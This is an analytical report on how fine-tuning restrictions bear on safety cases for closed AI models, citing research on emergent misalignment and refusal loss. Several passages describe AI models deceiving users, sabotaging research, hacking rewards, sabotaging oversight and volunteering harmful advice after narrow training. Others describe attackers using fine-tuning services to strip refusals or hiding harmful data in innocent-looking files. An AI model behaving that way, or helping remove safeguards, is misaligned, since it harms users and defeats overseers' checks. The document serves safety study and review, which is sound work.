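# Fine-Tuning Restrictions as Premises in Safety Arguments for Closed AI Models

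## Fine-tuning, closed models and safety cases

A closed model is an AI model whose developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini are closed models. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it as they please. Customers of a closed model can't, but several companies will retrain a model on a customer's behalf, and they sell this service as fine-tuning.

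Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Developers do a good deal of it themselves before release; here the word means training on a customer's data unless the text states otherwise. The company that runs the fine-tuning service and serves the result is the provider. Sometimes the provider is also the developer, as when OpenAI tunes its own models, and sometimes it is a cloud company: Microsoft sells tuning of OpenAI's models on its own platform. The base model is the developer's released model from which the fine-tuned one is made. (Researchers often use "base model" for the raw text predictor that exists before any assistant training, which is something else.)

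Developers argue that their closed models are safe partly because customers cannot retrain them, or can do so only within limits. How well these restrictions support that claim depends on what fine-tuning does to a model and on how the parts of a safety argument fit together.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

The default method is supervised fine-tuning. The customer writes a file of prompts, each with the answer the model should give. For each example, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired answer more probable, lowering −log p(answer | prompt) summed over the examples. One pass through the file is an epoch, and a job may run for several epochs.

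Microsoft's customer guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes a sample file of ten training examples for a chatbot that is factual and sarcastic. In one, the chatbot is asked for the largest planet and replies that it's called Jupiter, which you may or may not have heard of. The others cover general knowledge such as Antarctica, the Mona Lisa and the boiling point of water. A customer who trained on this file would want the chatbot to be sarcastic on every other subject too. Fine-tuning is useful because its effects spread beyond the training examples, but they can also spread in unwanted ways. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, training on narrow data produces harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts.

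Fine-tuning does not take much data. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a job needs at least 10 examples, and improvements show from 50 to 100. Microsoft considers 10 too few to make a noticeable difference and recommends hundreds or thousands, though it suggests starting with 50 good ones.

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with a scoring rule, called a grader. Over many rounds, the provider's system samples several answers to each prompt from the model, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives an example in which the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict (yes, no, or needs review) and an explanation. One grader checks the verdict against a reference, another language model scores the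 explanation between 0 and 1, and each counts for half of the total. A correct verdict with an explanation scored at 0.75 therefore gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, while the same explanation with a wrong verdict gets 0.375. OpenAI warns that the method cannot teach a task at which the model never succeeds, because there is no good answer to reinforce.

Customers influence training here at least as much through the grader as through the data. Google Cloud lets customers of its Gemini tuning service combine up to 16 scoring functions, including ones that run their own code. It also offers preference tuning, in which each training example is a pair of answers, one marked as better.

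### What the customer does and what the provider does

A customer can fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights. The details differ between providers, but the steps come in much the same order.

1. The customer prepares a file of examples and uploads it. Microsoft's system checks straight away that the file has the right format and is smaller than 512 MB.
2. The customer picks a base model, a method and some settings, or leaves the settings at their defaults. The usual ones are the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples go into one update of the weights) and the learning rate (how far each update moves them).
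3. The provider screens the data. Microsoft stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tells the customer which categories, such as violence or self-harm, caused the failure.
4. The provider trains the model on its own machines, which takes minutes to hours. Microsoft trains only a small set of parameters, by a method called low-rank adaptation. The customer can follow the training through figures such as the share of words that the model predicts correctly.
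5. The provider tests the result. OpenAI assesses the finished model in 13 categories, among them hate, violence, sexual content and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment.
6. The provider hosts the fine-tuned model, and the customer sends it prompts through the same interface as any other model.

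When fine-tuning finishes, the customer receives a model name to use in requests, typically the base model's name with a job number attached. The customer chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, and the provider controls everything between, so it can set a restriction at almost any step.

Providers restrict fine-tuning in four ways. Withholding means offering no fine-tuning for a given model. Under an approved-customer rule, the provider offers fine-tuning only to organisations it has vetted or invited. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reports that OpenAI made reinforcement fine-tuning available to "verified organizations". With data screening, the provider checks the training data before a job runs and rejects data that fail the check. Limits on training settings, such as the number of epochs or the size of the adapter, cap how strongly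 a job can change the model. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that many services train while the model's own weights stay fixed.

These restrictions change quickly, and the two largest sellers are currently moving in different directions. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before on 7 May 2026, narrowed access again in July, and will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions shut down a week later. Google Cloud has been adding models, and its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for 2026 list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash as a preview feature. Microsoft is somewhere between the two, with tuning of GPT-4.1 generally available and tuning of GPT-5 in private preview as of May 2026.

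### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries adopted the practice after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, once it was clear that following design rules did not guarantee a safe plant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposes using safety cases for the most capable AI systems. It divides a safety case into four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the case holds. The developer has the burden of proof, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

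Critics think safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Few people have measured whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge both points but still favour safety cases, largely because writing out the argument exposes hidden assumptions. They also note that the safety frameworks AI companies already publish implicitly contain such arguments. The analysis that follows applies to those looser arguments as well as to full safety cases.

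In a hypothetical safety case, a developer sells access to a general assistant and claims that members of the public cannot get working instructions for a chemical weapon from it. For evidence, the developer hires chemists to send the model 1,000 variously disguised requests. The model refuses nearly all of them and gives nothing usable in response to the rest.

The step from this evidence to the claim assumes that the model the public uses is the model the chemists tested. This assumption is a premise, a statement that the argument needs to be true but that the test results do not establish. If any business can fine-tune the assistant and put the result on a public website, one of them may, on purpose or by accident, put up a version that refuses far fewer requests. This possibility is a defeater, a fact or possibility that, if true, undermines a claim or the step that leads to it. The chemists'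 results would still be accurate, but they would no longer cover every version the public can use.

A developer can decline to offer fine-tuning. The safety case can then use the premise that customers cannot fine-tune the model, which is easy to check. If the developer instead offers fine-tuning and screens the data, the safety case needs the premise that no dataset that passes the screen will weaken the model's refusals. This premise is much stronger because it covers every file a customer might upload, and it needs its own evidence. Safety cases differ in whether they would fail without such a premise or only lose some support.

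### The misuse argument and the alignment argument

The chemical weapon example is a misuse argument, an argument that a model will not give dangerous help to people who seek it. The danger starts with a person who means harm, and the developer's evidence covers how often the model refuses such people, how well filters catch the rest, and how quickly staff notice suspicious accounts.

An alignment argument is an argument that a model will not behave harmfully of its own accord. Such harm does not require a malicious user. If an accountant asks for help with a spreadsheet, the model might deceive her, sabotage the work, or use its access to her files for a goal nobody gave it. A record of refused requests is poor evidence that a model will not do this, because the accountant never asked for anything a model should refuse. The developer has to examine how the model behaves on ordinary work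 and when it has an opportunity to do harm.

Buhl and colleagues make roughly this distinction for systems with dangerous capabilities, whose developers could argue either that safeguards are effective or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. For weaker systems, they describe a simpler "inability argument" that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. As models grow more capable, developers can no longer make this argument and have to rely on the other two.

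Fine-tuning can damage both the misuse argument and the alignment argument. A customer who wants dangerous help has a motive to train away the model's refusals, so vetting customers gives the misuse argument some protection. The alignment argument can fail even when a customer means no harm, because an ordinary or slightly flawed dataset can change the model's behavior in other areas. Vetting helps less in this case because the customer would pass.

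### Why test results do not pass to a fine-tuned model

OpenAI describes a fine-tuning job in its reference for programmers as "creating a new model from a given dataset". Google Cloud also describes the output as a new model, one that combines the newly learned parameters with the original. This is literally true, because if the base model computes with weights W, the fine-tuned model computes with W + Δ, where Δ is the change the job produced. The developer's tests before release are evidence about W. Treating them as evidence about W + Δ requires the premise that Δ did not change the tested behaviour.

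Often that premise is reasonable. A model tuned to sort invoices keeps nearly everything it had before, so if the developer found that its French was good, it probably still is. But a small Δ does not guarantee a small change in any particular behaviour, and refusals turned out early on to be fragile. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarised a study in which researchers used the public fine-tuning service to undo the safety behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a handful of examples and at trivial cost. The resulting models complied with requests for malware and hate speech. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model (OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed it for shutdown on 23 October 2026), and the attack may not be as easy on current models or on services that screen data more strictly. Still, the study shows that any findings OpenAI had about a model's refusals do not automatically apply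 to its fine-tuned versions.

Providers do not assume that a base model's test results carry over to its fine-tuned versions, so they test each model after training. OpenAI repeats its 13 checks for every fine-tuning job and tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

One fine-tuning job can also produce more than one model. OpenAI and Microsoft save a usable copy, called a checkpoint, at the end of each epoch and keep the last three, any of which the customer can deploy. Customers can also fine-tune a fine-tuned model repeatedly, so a deployed model may be several jobs removed from any model the developer examined.

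A developer can try to deal with this through the scope of the safety case. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the scope includes a margin for improvements after release, including additional training that uses about a tenth of the computation used in pre-training, and the developer must write a new case once the margin runs out. A customer's fine-tuning job on fifty examples would use a tiny fraction of that margin. Measuring computation is sensible in their sketch, which is an inability argument, because so little training will hardly make a model more capable. It works badly if the developer is relying on refusals or good conduct, which a tiny job may alter. That developer must either limit the scope to the base model and write a separate case for each fine-tuned version, or extend the scope to every model that customers might make from the base model, none of which exists when the developer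 writes the case.

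## When a safety argument depends on a fine-tuning restriction

Only a few premises in a safety argument are load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion would lose most of its support if they were false. Whether a fine-tuning restriction is one of them depends on the rest of the argument, so a restriction that is vital to one developer's argument may hardly matter to another's.

### The removal test

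A reviewer can test whether a safety argument depends on a premise by estimating how confident to be in the conclusion if the premise is true and if it is false, then comparing the two estimates.

Take the developer whose chemists sent 1,000 disguised requests and got no usable instructions for a chemical weapon. The conclusion is that members of the public cannot get such instructions from the assistant, and the premise is that customers cannot fine-tune it. Suppose a reviewer would be 99% confident in the conclusion if the premise held and 50% confident if it did not, since a version with weaker refusals might or might not give working instructions. The reviewer is 90% sure that the premise holds. Overall confidence in the conclusion is then

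0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941.

Overall confidence in the conclusion is p × a + (1 − p) × b, where p is confidence in the premise, a is confidence in the conclusion if the premise is true, and b is confidence in the conclusion if the premise is false.

The fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.941 raises the chance of being wrong almost sixfold, from 1% to 5.9%, and 5 of those 5.9 points come from the cases in which customers can fine-tune after all. More work by the chemists would hardly help, because even making the conclusion certain for the model they tested (a = 1) would raise overall confidence only to 0.95. To reach 0.98 with the other figures at their original values, the reviewer would have to be about 98% sure of the premise that customers cannot fine-tune.

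The same safety case also has the premise that all the chemists held doctorates. If this is false, confidence in the conclusion might fall from 0.99 to 0.97. A reviewer who is 90% sure of the premise would have 0.988 confidence in the conclusion, and one who is 50% sure would have 0.98. Doubt about a premise matters more when the gap between a and b is larger. Ten points of doubt about fine-tuning lower confidence in the conclusion by 4.9 points, while ten points of doubt about the doctorates lower it by 0.2. There is no official threshold for how large the gap must be before a safety case counts as depending on a premise. A sensible test is whether b alone would justify releasing the model, and for chemical weapons even 0.9 probably wouldn't.

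These numbers are judgements, and people who write safety cases disagree about how far to trust them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later safety cases give every claim a probability and carry these up through the argument. They also don't set a number for the acceptable level of cyber risk, because it would suggest a rigour that nobody has yet. The removal test still works with fairly imprecise numbers. If b in the chemists' case is 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5, overall confidence is 0.921 or 0.961, and the fine-tuning premise still matters far more than the doctorates.

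One way the test can mislead is that a reviewer may consider only one of the ways the premise could be false. "Customers cannot fine-tune the model" is false if a single hospital has a private arrangement, and also if anyone with a credit card can do it. The value of b should be an average over the ways the premise might fail, weighted by how likely each is. A reviewer who considers only the hospital will set b too high.

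The other problem is that safeguards can back each other up, which hides how much the argument depends on each. Suppose that the assistant refuses dangerous requests and that a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers, blocks the harmful ones. Confidence in safety might be 0.99 if both work, 0.96 if only one works, and 0.4 if neither does. A reviewer who removes one at a time sees confidence fall by only 0.03 and concludes that the argument depends on neither. But fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and confidence then falls by 0.56 if the classifier fails too.

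### Scope, safeguards and unstated assumptions

A load-bearing premise is easy to confuse with three other things in a safety case.

A fine-tuning restriction can be a statement of scope. If a safety case covers only the base model, a badly behaved fine-tuned version does not refute it. The distinction is harder to maintain when a company's board reads such a case and approves a product that includes a fine-tuning service. The board has concluded that the whole product is safe, but the document argued only that the base model is. The scope statement then becomes a premise of the board's conclusion, which holds only if fine-tuned versions are either absent or as safe as the base model.

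A safeguard is something the developer does or builds, whereas a premise is a claim that can be true or false. Data screening is a safeguard, and the claim that it catches every file that would weaken refusals is a premise. The two are hardest to tell apart when a developer withholds fine-tuning, because "we do not offer fine-tuning" and "outsiders cannot fine-tune the model" sound like the same claim. If a cloud company that hosts the model under licence starts its own tuning service, or a thief copies the weights, the premise that outsiders cannot fine-tune the model becomes false even though the developer is still withholding fine-tuning.

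Knowing that an assumption is unstated doesn't help a reviewer judge how much the conclusion depends on it. Every argument leaves out many assumptions, most of them harmless. The ones that cause trouble were true when the author left them out. For example, a developer with no tuning service has no reason to mention fine-tuning in its safety case. If a product team launches a tuning service eighteen months later, every sentence in the safety case may still be true, but the argument no longer shows that what customers use is safe. Checking the document line by line would not reveal this.

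### The argument in three steps

Stripped of detail, the argument that carries test results over to customers is short.

1. The tested model behaves acceptably.
2. What customers use is that model, or one that differs from it in no way that matters.
3. So what customers use is acceptable.

Safety engineers call this kind of reasoning substitution. The author replaces a claim that is hard to support with a similar claim that is easier to test, and adds a side-claim explaining why the two are similar enough. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a developer wants to show that a model is poor at finding security flaws and shows instead that it fails a set of test tasks. The side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. Step 2 is the same kind of side-claim, and a fine-tuned version that misbehaves is a defeater for it.

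"In no way that matters" has to refer to a particular conclusion. A chatbot that has learned sarcasm differs from its base model, but the difference has no bearing on chemical weapons. Let h stand for how often a model does the harmful thing in question, for example the share of the chemists' requests that get a usable answer. With W + Δ for a fine-tuned model's weights, as before, step 2 requires that

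h(W + Δ) ≤ h(W) + ε

for every Δ that customers can produce and put into use, where ε is the largest rise that the safety case can tolerate.

Restrictions can support this in two ways. If customers cannot fine-tune at all, the developer can make the absence claim, that no fine-tuned versions exist. The only possible Δ is then zero, so the inequality holds automatically. If customers can fine-tune, the developer needs the closeness claim, that every version the restrictions allow is close enough to the base model. An auditor can check the absence claim by looking at the service, the contracts and the access logs, without knowing anything about machine learning. The closeness claim depends on how fine-tuning generalises, that is, on how training with one file changes the model's answers to prompts that are not in the file.

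Withholding fine-tuning supports the absence claim, while data screening and limits on training settings can support only the closeness claim. An approved-customer rule supports the absence claim for everyone the provider turns away, though those people may still use an approved customer's fine-tuned model on a public website. Approval is evidence that a customer probably means no harm, which is some evidence about what they will train on and much weaker evidence about what the training will do.

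The closeness claim also gets harder to sustain as a service grows, because it covers every fine-tuned version. Suppose fine-tuning jobs are independent and one in 10,000 produces a version that differs in a way that matters. The chance that at least one such version exists is about 10% after 1,000 jobs and about 63% after 10,000. How much this weakens the safety case depends on its conclusion. One version that gives weapon instructions would refute a claim that nobody can get them. If the claim is about total harm, the number of people using the bad version also matters.

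### Misuse arguments that rely on safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through step 2 in more detail than most, but never mentions fine-tuning by customers. In its example, a developer has an assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm, for example with a pathogen. The developer argues that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. To support this, it hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and records how long the team needs to get harmful requests answered.

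A risk model then turns those times into probabilities. Its central equation is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of harmful requests the novice needs answered, Q is how many the novice would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get those answers. The functions p_pre and p_post give the novice's chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards. In this calculation, safeguards help only by delaying the novice. If a novice needs 100 answers at five a day, the unprotected model takes 20 days. If each answer also takes two days of evasion, the novice needs 220 days to reach the same chance of success, and most will have given up by then.

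Fine-tuning would change the shape of E(r). A novice who could train away the model's refusals would need perhaps a week to prepare the dataset and run the job, and after that each further request would take almost no time. The 220 days would fall to 27, unless classifiers also monitored the fine-tuned version and caught the requests. The novices in the paper have up to $30,000, far more than it cost researchers to undo the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A red team that only sends prompts would never measure this route.

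Clymer and colleagues rely on step 2 in three of their numbered claims:

- **C2.2.1.3** holds that the safeguards in the evaluation are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones. The evidence is that the two differ only in how often the developer patches weaknesses, which it does more often during the evaluation. If customers can fine-tune, there is another difference, because refusal training is one of the safeguards and it resides in weights that customers can have changed.
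- **C2.2.1.5** holds that the model behaves in deployment as it did in testing. The paper considers three reasons why it might not: misbehaviour that appears only in rare situations, tampering with the training data, and a model that feigns good behaviour under test. It dismisses tampering because nobody able to poison the data would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens. With a fine-tuning service, the novice chooses some of the training data and has exactly that motive.
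- **C3** holds that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence is that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. A person who wants a weapon has the motive, and a fine-tuning service may supply the ability.

C3 carries the most weight, since the rest of the argument shows only that the assistant is safe *if* the safeguards stay in place.

The omission is forgivable because nothing suggests that the hypothetical developer sells fine-tuning, and if it doesn't, all three claims can stand as written. But a real developer that sells fine-tuning might copy the example without noticing that the argument depends on a fine-tuning restriction the example never states. The paper's own rule for red teaming would address this. The red team should have at least as much access to the model and its safeguards as a novice would, so a developer that sells fine-tuning would have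 to let the red team fine-tune.

The paper includes a version of the removal test that simulates the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method of rewording any request so that the model answers as though it had no safeguards. With the paper's example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. So a premise can fail without risk crossing the threshold if the developer notices in time. A jailbreak that people trade online is fairly easy to notice, and the red team watches for it. One customer's private fine-tuned model would leave no trace on the internet, so the developer would have to find it by monitoring its own service.

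Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states the premise openly. It lists three routes to a model's dangerous capabilities: the ordinary interface, the fine-tuning interface, and bypassing both, for instance by stealing the weights. An attacker using the fine-tuning interface trains the model on harmful data to weaken its safeguards, then sends it harmful requests. If the provider blocks harmful data, the attacker may hide the harmful content in data that looks innocent. The paper calls for red teams to attack all three routes.

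They also treat limits on fine-tuning as a form of access control. A developer might require customers to hand their data to an internal team, which would tune the model and test it before returning it. They acknowledge that training data is harder to screen than ordinary prompts because it allows many more attacks, and that even benign-looking data can remove safeguards. They are therefore admitting that the closeness claim is in doubt, even though their company sells a tuning service. Their paper describes a research approach that they call exploratory, and it doesn't commit Google to any particular rule for Gemini customers.

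Company safety frameworks leave more unstated, at least in the common pattern that *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models. In this pattern, a company first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with weapons. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both stages apply to "a model", and the Forum's outline does not settle whether a customer's fine-tuned version is the same model or a new one that needs its own assessment. A company could therefore follow the whole pattern without ever writing down step 2. The Forum does suggest controls for fine-tuning, including screening users, classifying datasets and comparing a model before and after training, but it lists them under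 promising research directions, as things developers "could" do.

### Inability arguments

When a developer argues that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, restrictions on fine-tuning may hardly matter. Goemans and colleagues sketch such an argument for cyberattacks, which is meant to hold even if the model has no safeguards. Evaluators fine-tune the model themselves to try to get the best possible performance from it, and the argument's definition of a realistic setting includes fine-tuning, extra software tools and internet access. The argument therefore already covers fine-tuned versions, and confidence in its conclusion would barely change if customers turned out to be able to fine-tune the model.

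The paper notes that a state might own a private collection of software vulnerabilities and could train the model on better examples than the evaluators have. A ban on fine-tuning would help a little with this defeater, but the paper instead proposes setting the capability threshold cautiously enough to leave room for such improvement. The attacker in its worked example is a technically minded amateur with about $1,000 and a few weeks, who is unlikely to outdo a team of professional evaluators.

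The situation is different if the developer made the model weak. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a finished model forget it, which researchers call unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum warns that targeted fine-tuning on small datasets may restore unlearned abilities, and that customers can get around both methods by supplying the missing knowledge in training or in a long prompt. A safety case that relies on removing knowledge must therefore assume that nobody puts it back. If two models score equally badly on a chemistry test, one because it never had the ability and the other because the developer suppressed it, a fine-tuning restriction could be incidental to the first model's safety case but essential to the second's. Even a total ban on fine-tuning would still let customers supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

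Shah and colleagues rely on this premise when they discuss suppressing capabilities. Their ideal is a model in which restoring an ability takes about as much effort as creating it from scratch, so that the model would withstand malicious fine-tuning. They accept that present methods fall short of this but think partial suppression is still worthwhile, particularly for closed models, where the developer tightly controls access to the weights. However, control of the weights is not quite the right condition, because customers of a fine-tuning service can change the weights without direct access to them. Partial suppression protects a closed model only if the developer also withholds fine-tuning or can defend the closeness claim.

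### Alignment arguments

An alignment argument also needs step 2, which here covers how the model behaves on ordinary work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent by having two copies debate each other in front of a simulated human judge, with rewards designed to make honesty the winning strategy. The developer then needs to show that the agent stays honest in use.

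This safety argument relies on continued training during deployment. The developer keeps putting the agent's answers and actions through debate and retraining it with the same rewards, so that its error rate cannot drift past a fixed limit. The agent runs in an offline data centre, and only company staff use it. Since there are no customers, customer fine-tuning is outside the argument's scope rather than excluded by a hidden premise.

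The paper says that even within the company, a second copy of the system, which answers researchers' questions interactively, needs a separate safety argument, partly because the developer may fine-tune it differently after the debate training. If the developer's own fine-tuning is a reason for a separate argument, fine-tuning by outsiders surely is too.

Small changes in the error rate matter a great deal because the safety argument depends on how the number of bad actions the agent is likely to take compares with the number that successful sabotage would require. With invented figures, an agent that performs 10,000 actions at an error rate of 0.1% makes about 10 errors, which is safe if sabotage needs 50. If a customer's training raised the error rate to 1%, the agent would make about 100. The customer might not notice the change, since the agent would still get 99% of its work right, down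 from 99.9%.

Shah and colleagues describe alignment as a property of the model itself, so someone can assess it by examining the model, without studying where people use it. This is convenient for a developer with one model, but a provider with thousands of fine-tuned versions would have to examine each one separately. The debate sketch expresses doubt that current techniques can make its argument strong even for a single agent in a sealed data centre.

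### Three developers

Three imaginary developers illustrate the differences. Each sells a closed model and claims both that the public cannot get working instructions for a chemical weapon from it and that it will not deceive its users or sabotage their work.

Developer A offers no fine-tuning. Developer B withholds it from its newest model but offers it to approved customers on an older, weaker one. Developer C offers it on its current model to anyone with an account, screens the training data, and limits the number of epochs and the size of the adapter.

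The table applies the removal test to the weapon claim. The figures are invented, and *a* (the confidence in the conclusion if the premise is true) is 0.99 throughout.

| Developer | What step 2 needs | Confidence in that premise (p) | Confidence in the conclusion if it is false (b) | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No fine-tuned versions exist | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| B, older model | Versions made by approved customers are close enough | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.984 |
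| C | Every version that passes the screen and the limits is close enough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.892 |

B is much less sure of its premise than A but reaches the same conclusion. Its older model knows too little chemistry to help a poisoner much, even with its refusals removed, so B's argument holds even if B is wrong about its customers. B's approval process contributes little to the model's safety.

B's advantage is smaller for the claim about deception and sabotage. A model that cannot design a weapon can still lie to an accountant, so b might be 0.6 instead of 0.95, which lowers overall confidence to about 0.93. Vetting also helps B less with this claim, because an honest customer's data can cause emergent misalignment. A's premise supports both claims equally well, because a version that does not exist can do neither kind of harm.

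C is in the weakest position on both claims and can improve it in two ways. It can raise p, making the closeness claim more credible, by screening better, tightening its limits or testing each fine-tuned model. It can also raise b by adding protection that works even when the closeness claim fails, such as classifiers that customers' training cannot alter. On the weapon claim, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring C to 0.941, while raising only b, from 0.5 to 0.8, would bring it to 0.952. If C is unsure how fine-tuning generalises, it may find the second improvement easier to demonstrate, although a classifier that detects weapon recipes would not stop the model from lying to the accountant.

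## How narrow training data can change behaviour broadly

In 2025, researchers accidentally found a counterexample to an obvious defence of Developer C's closeness claim. Developer C sells fine-tuning to anyone with an account. It could argue that a customer who trains the model on tax forms changes only how it handles tax forms, so the developer's tests of everything else still hold.

### The insecure-code experiment

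Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, as a paying customer would. *Nature* published a version of their study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Their training file contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. In one example, a program is meant to fetch alerts from a company's web addresses, but its check lets some outside addresses through. The users did not ask for flaws, and the answers did not warn of them.

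The group then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming. The eight main questions are short and open-ended. In one, the user is bored, in another they want to make money quickly, and in a third they offer to grant the model one wish. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash, or called for eradicating humanity.

GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well the answer fits human values, and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold set to exclude gibberish. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. But the group had selected those eight questions. On 48 others, which it had registered before running the test, the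 rate was 6%. Across all 56 questions, the rate was about 8%.

Two control datasets help isolate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. A model trained on it showed no broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code does not cause the problem by itself. The other kept the same insecure answers, but its users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. A model trained on it showed no broad misalignment either, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lies in the intention the answers imply. Someone who gives a user insecure code probably means harm if the user is unsuspecting, but probably not if the user is a teacher who asked for it.

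Later work found that the teaching control can also produce misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same file and got almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions as normally worded. When they wrapped each question in a note about preparing materials for a class, the rate averaged 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching file reached only 0.3%. A good reason for the bad code therefore reduces the effect, but in some models the normally worded questions miss part of what remains.

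### Other data with the same effect

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Training GPT-4o on the correct answers did not misalign it. Training it on wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, more so than training it on insecure code. Asked for ways to get money quickly, a version trained on bad car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

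Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment in smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. Wang and colleagues report that some of those models, with only 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. They also report that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, was enough to cause the effect. Dubiński and colleagues add bad security advice to the list, which they tested on DeepSeek-V3.1.

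A customer can use reinforcement fine-tuning to make a model misaligned without writing any bad answers. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, or to insecure code. The model found the bad answers by itself and became misaligned well beyond those subjects. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the team concluded that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

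Training on reward hacking can also cause broad changes in behaviour. A model hacks its reward when it scores well by exploiting a weakness in the marking instead of doing the task properly, for instance by stuffing an essay with keywords because the marker counts them. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that training on harmless tasks of this kind also produced emergent misalignment, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of many triggers. Wang and colleagues had a more mixed result with real coding problems. Their reward-hacking model gave no misaligned answers on their standard questions, but it deceived more, made more things up and sabotaged oversight more often.

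Susceptibility varies between models. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on insecure code produces the effect in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families only in versions specialised for programming. A developer can't assume that its own model behaves like GPT-4o, since it may be more or less susceptible.

### Refusal loss is a separate change

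Researchers knew before 2025 that fine-tuning could damage a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), the study that Stanford HAI summarised, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a handful of examples, and the same attack worked on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

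Qi and colleagues' results with ordinary data are more troubling for a developer that trusts its customers. They trained for a single epoch on each of Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
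| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. The model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

These tests measured refusal loss, a fine-tuned model's greater readiness to comply with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, the model volunteers something dangerous to a user who has asked for nothing harmful, such as one who only says she is bored.

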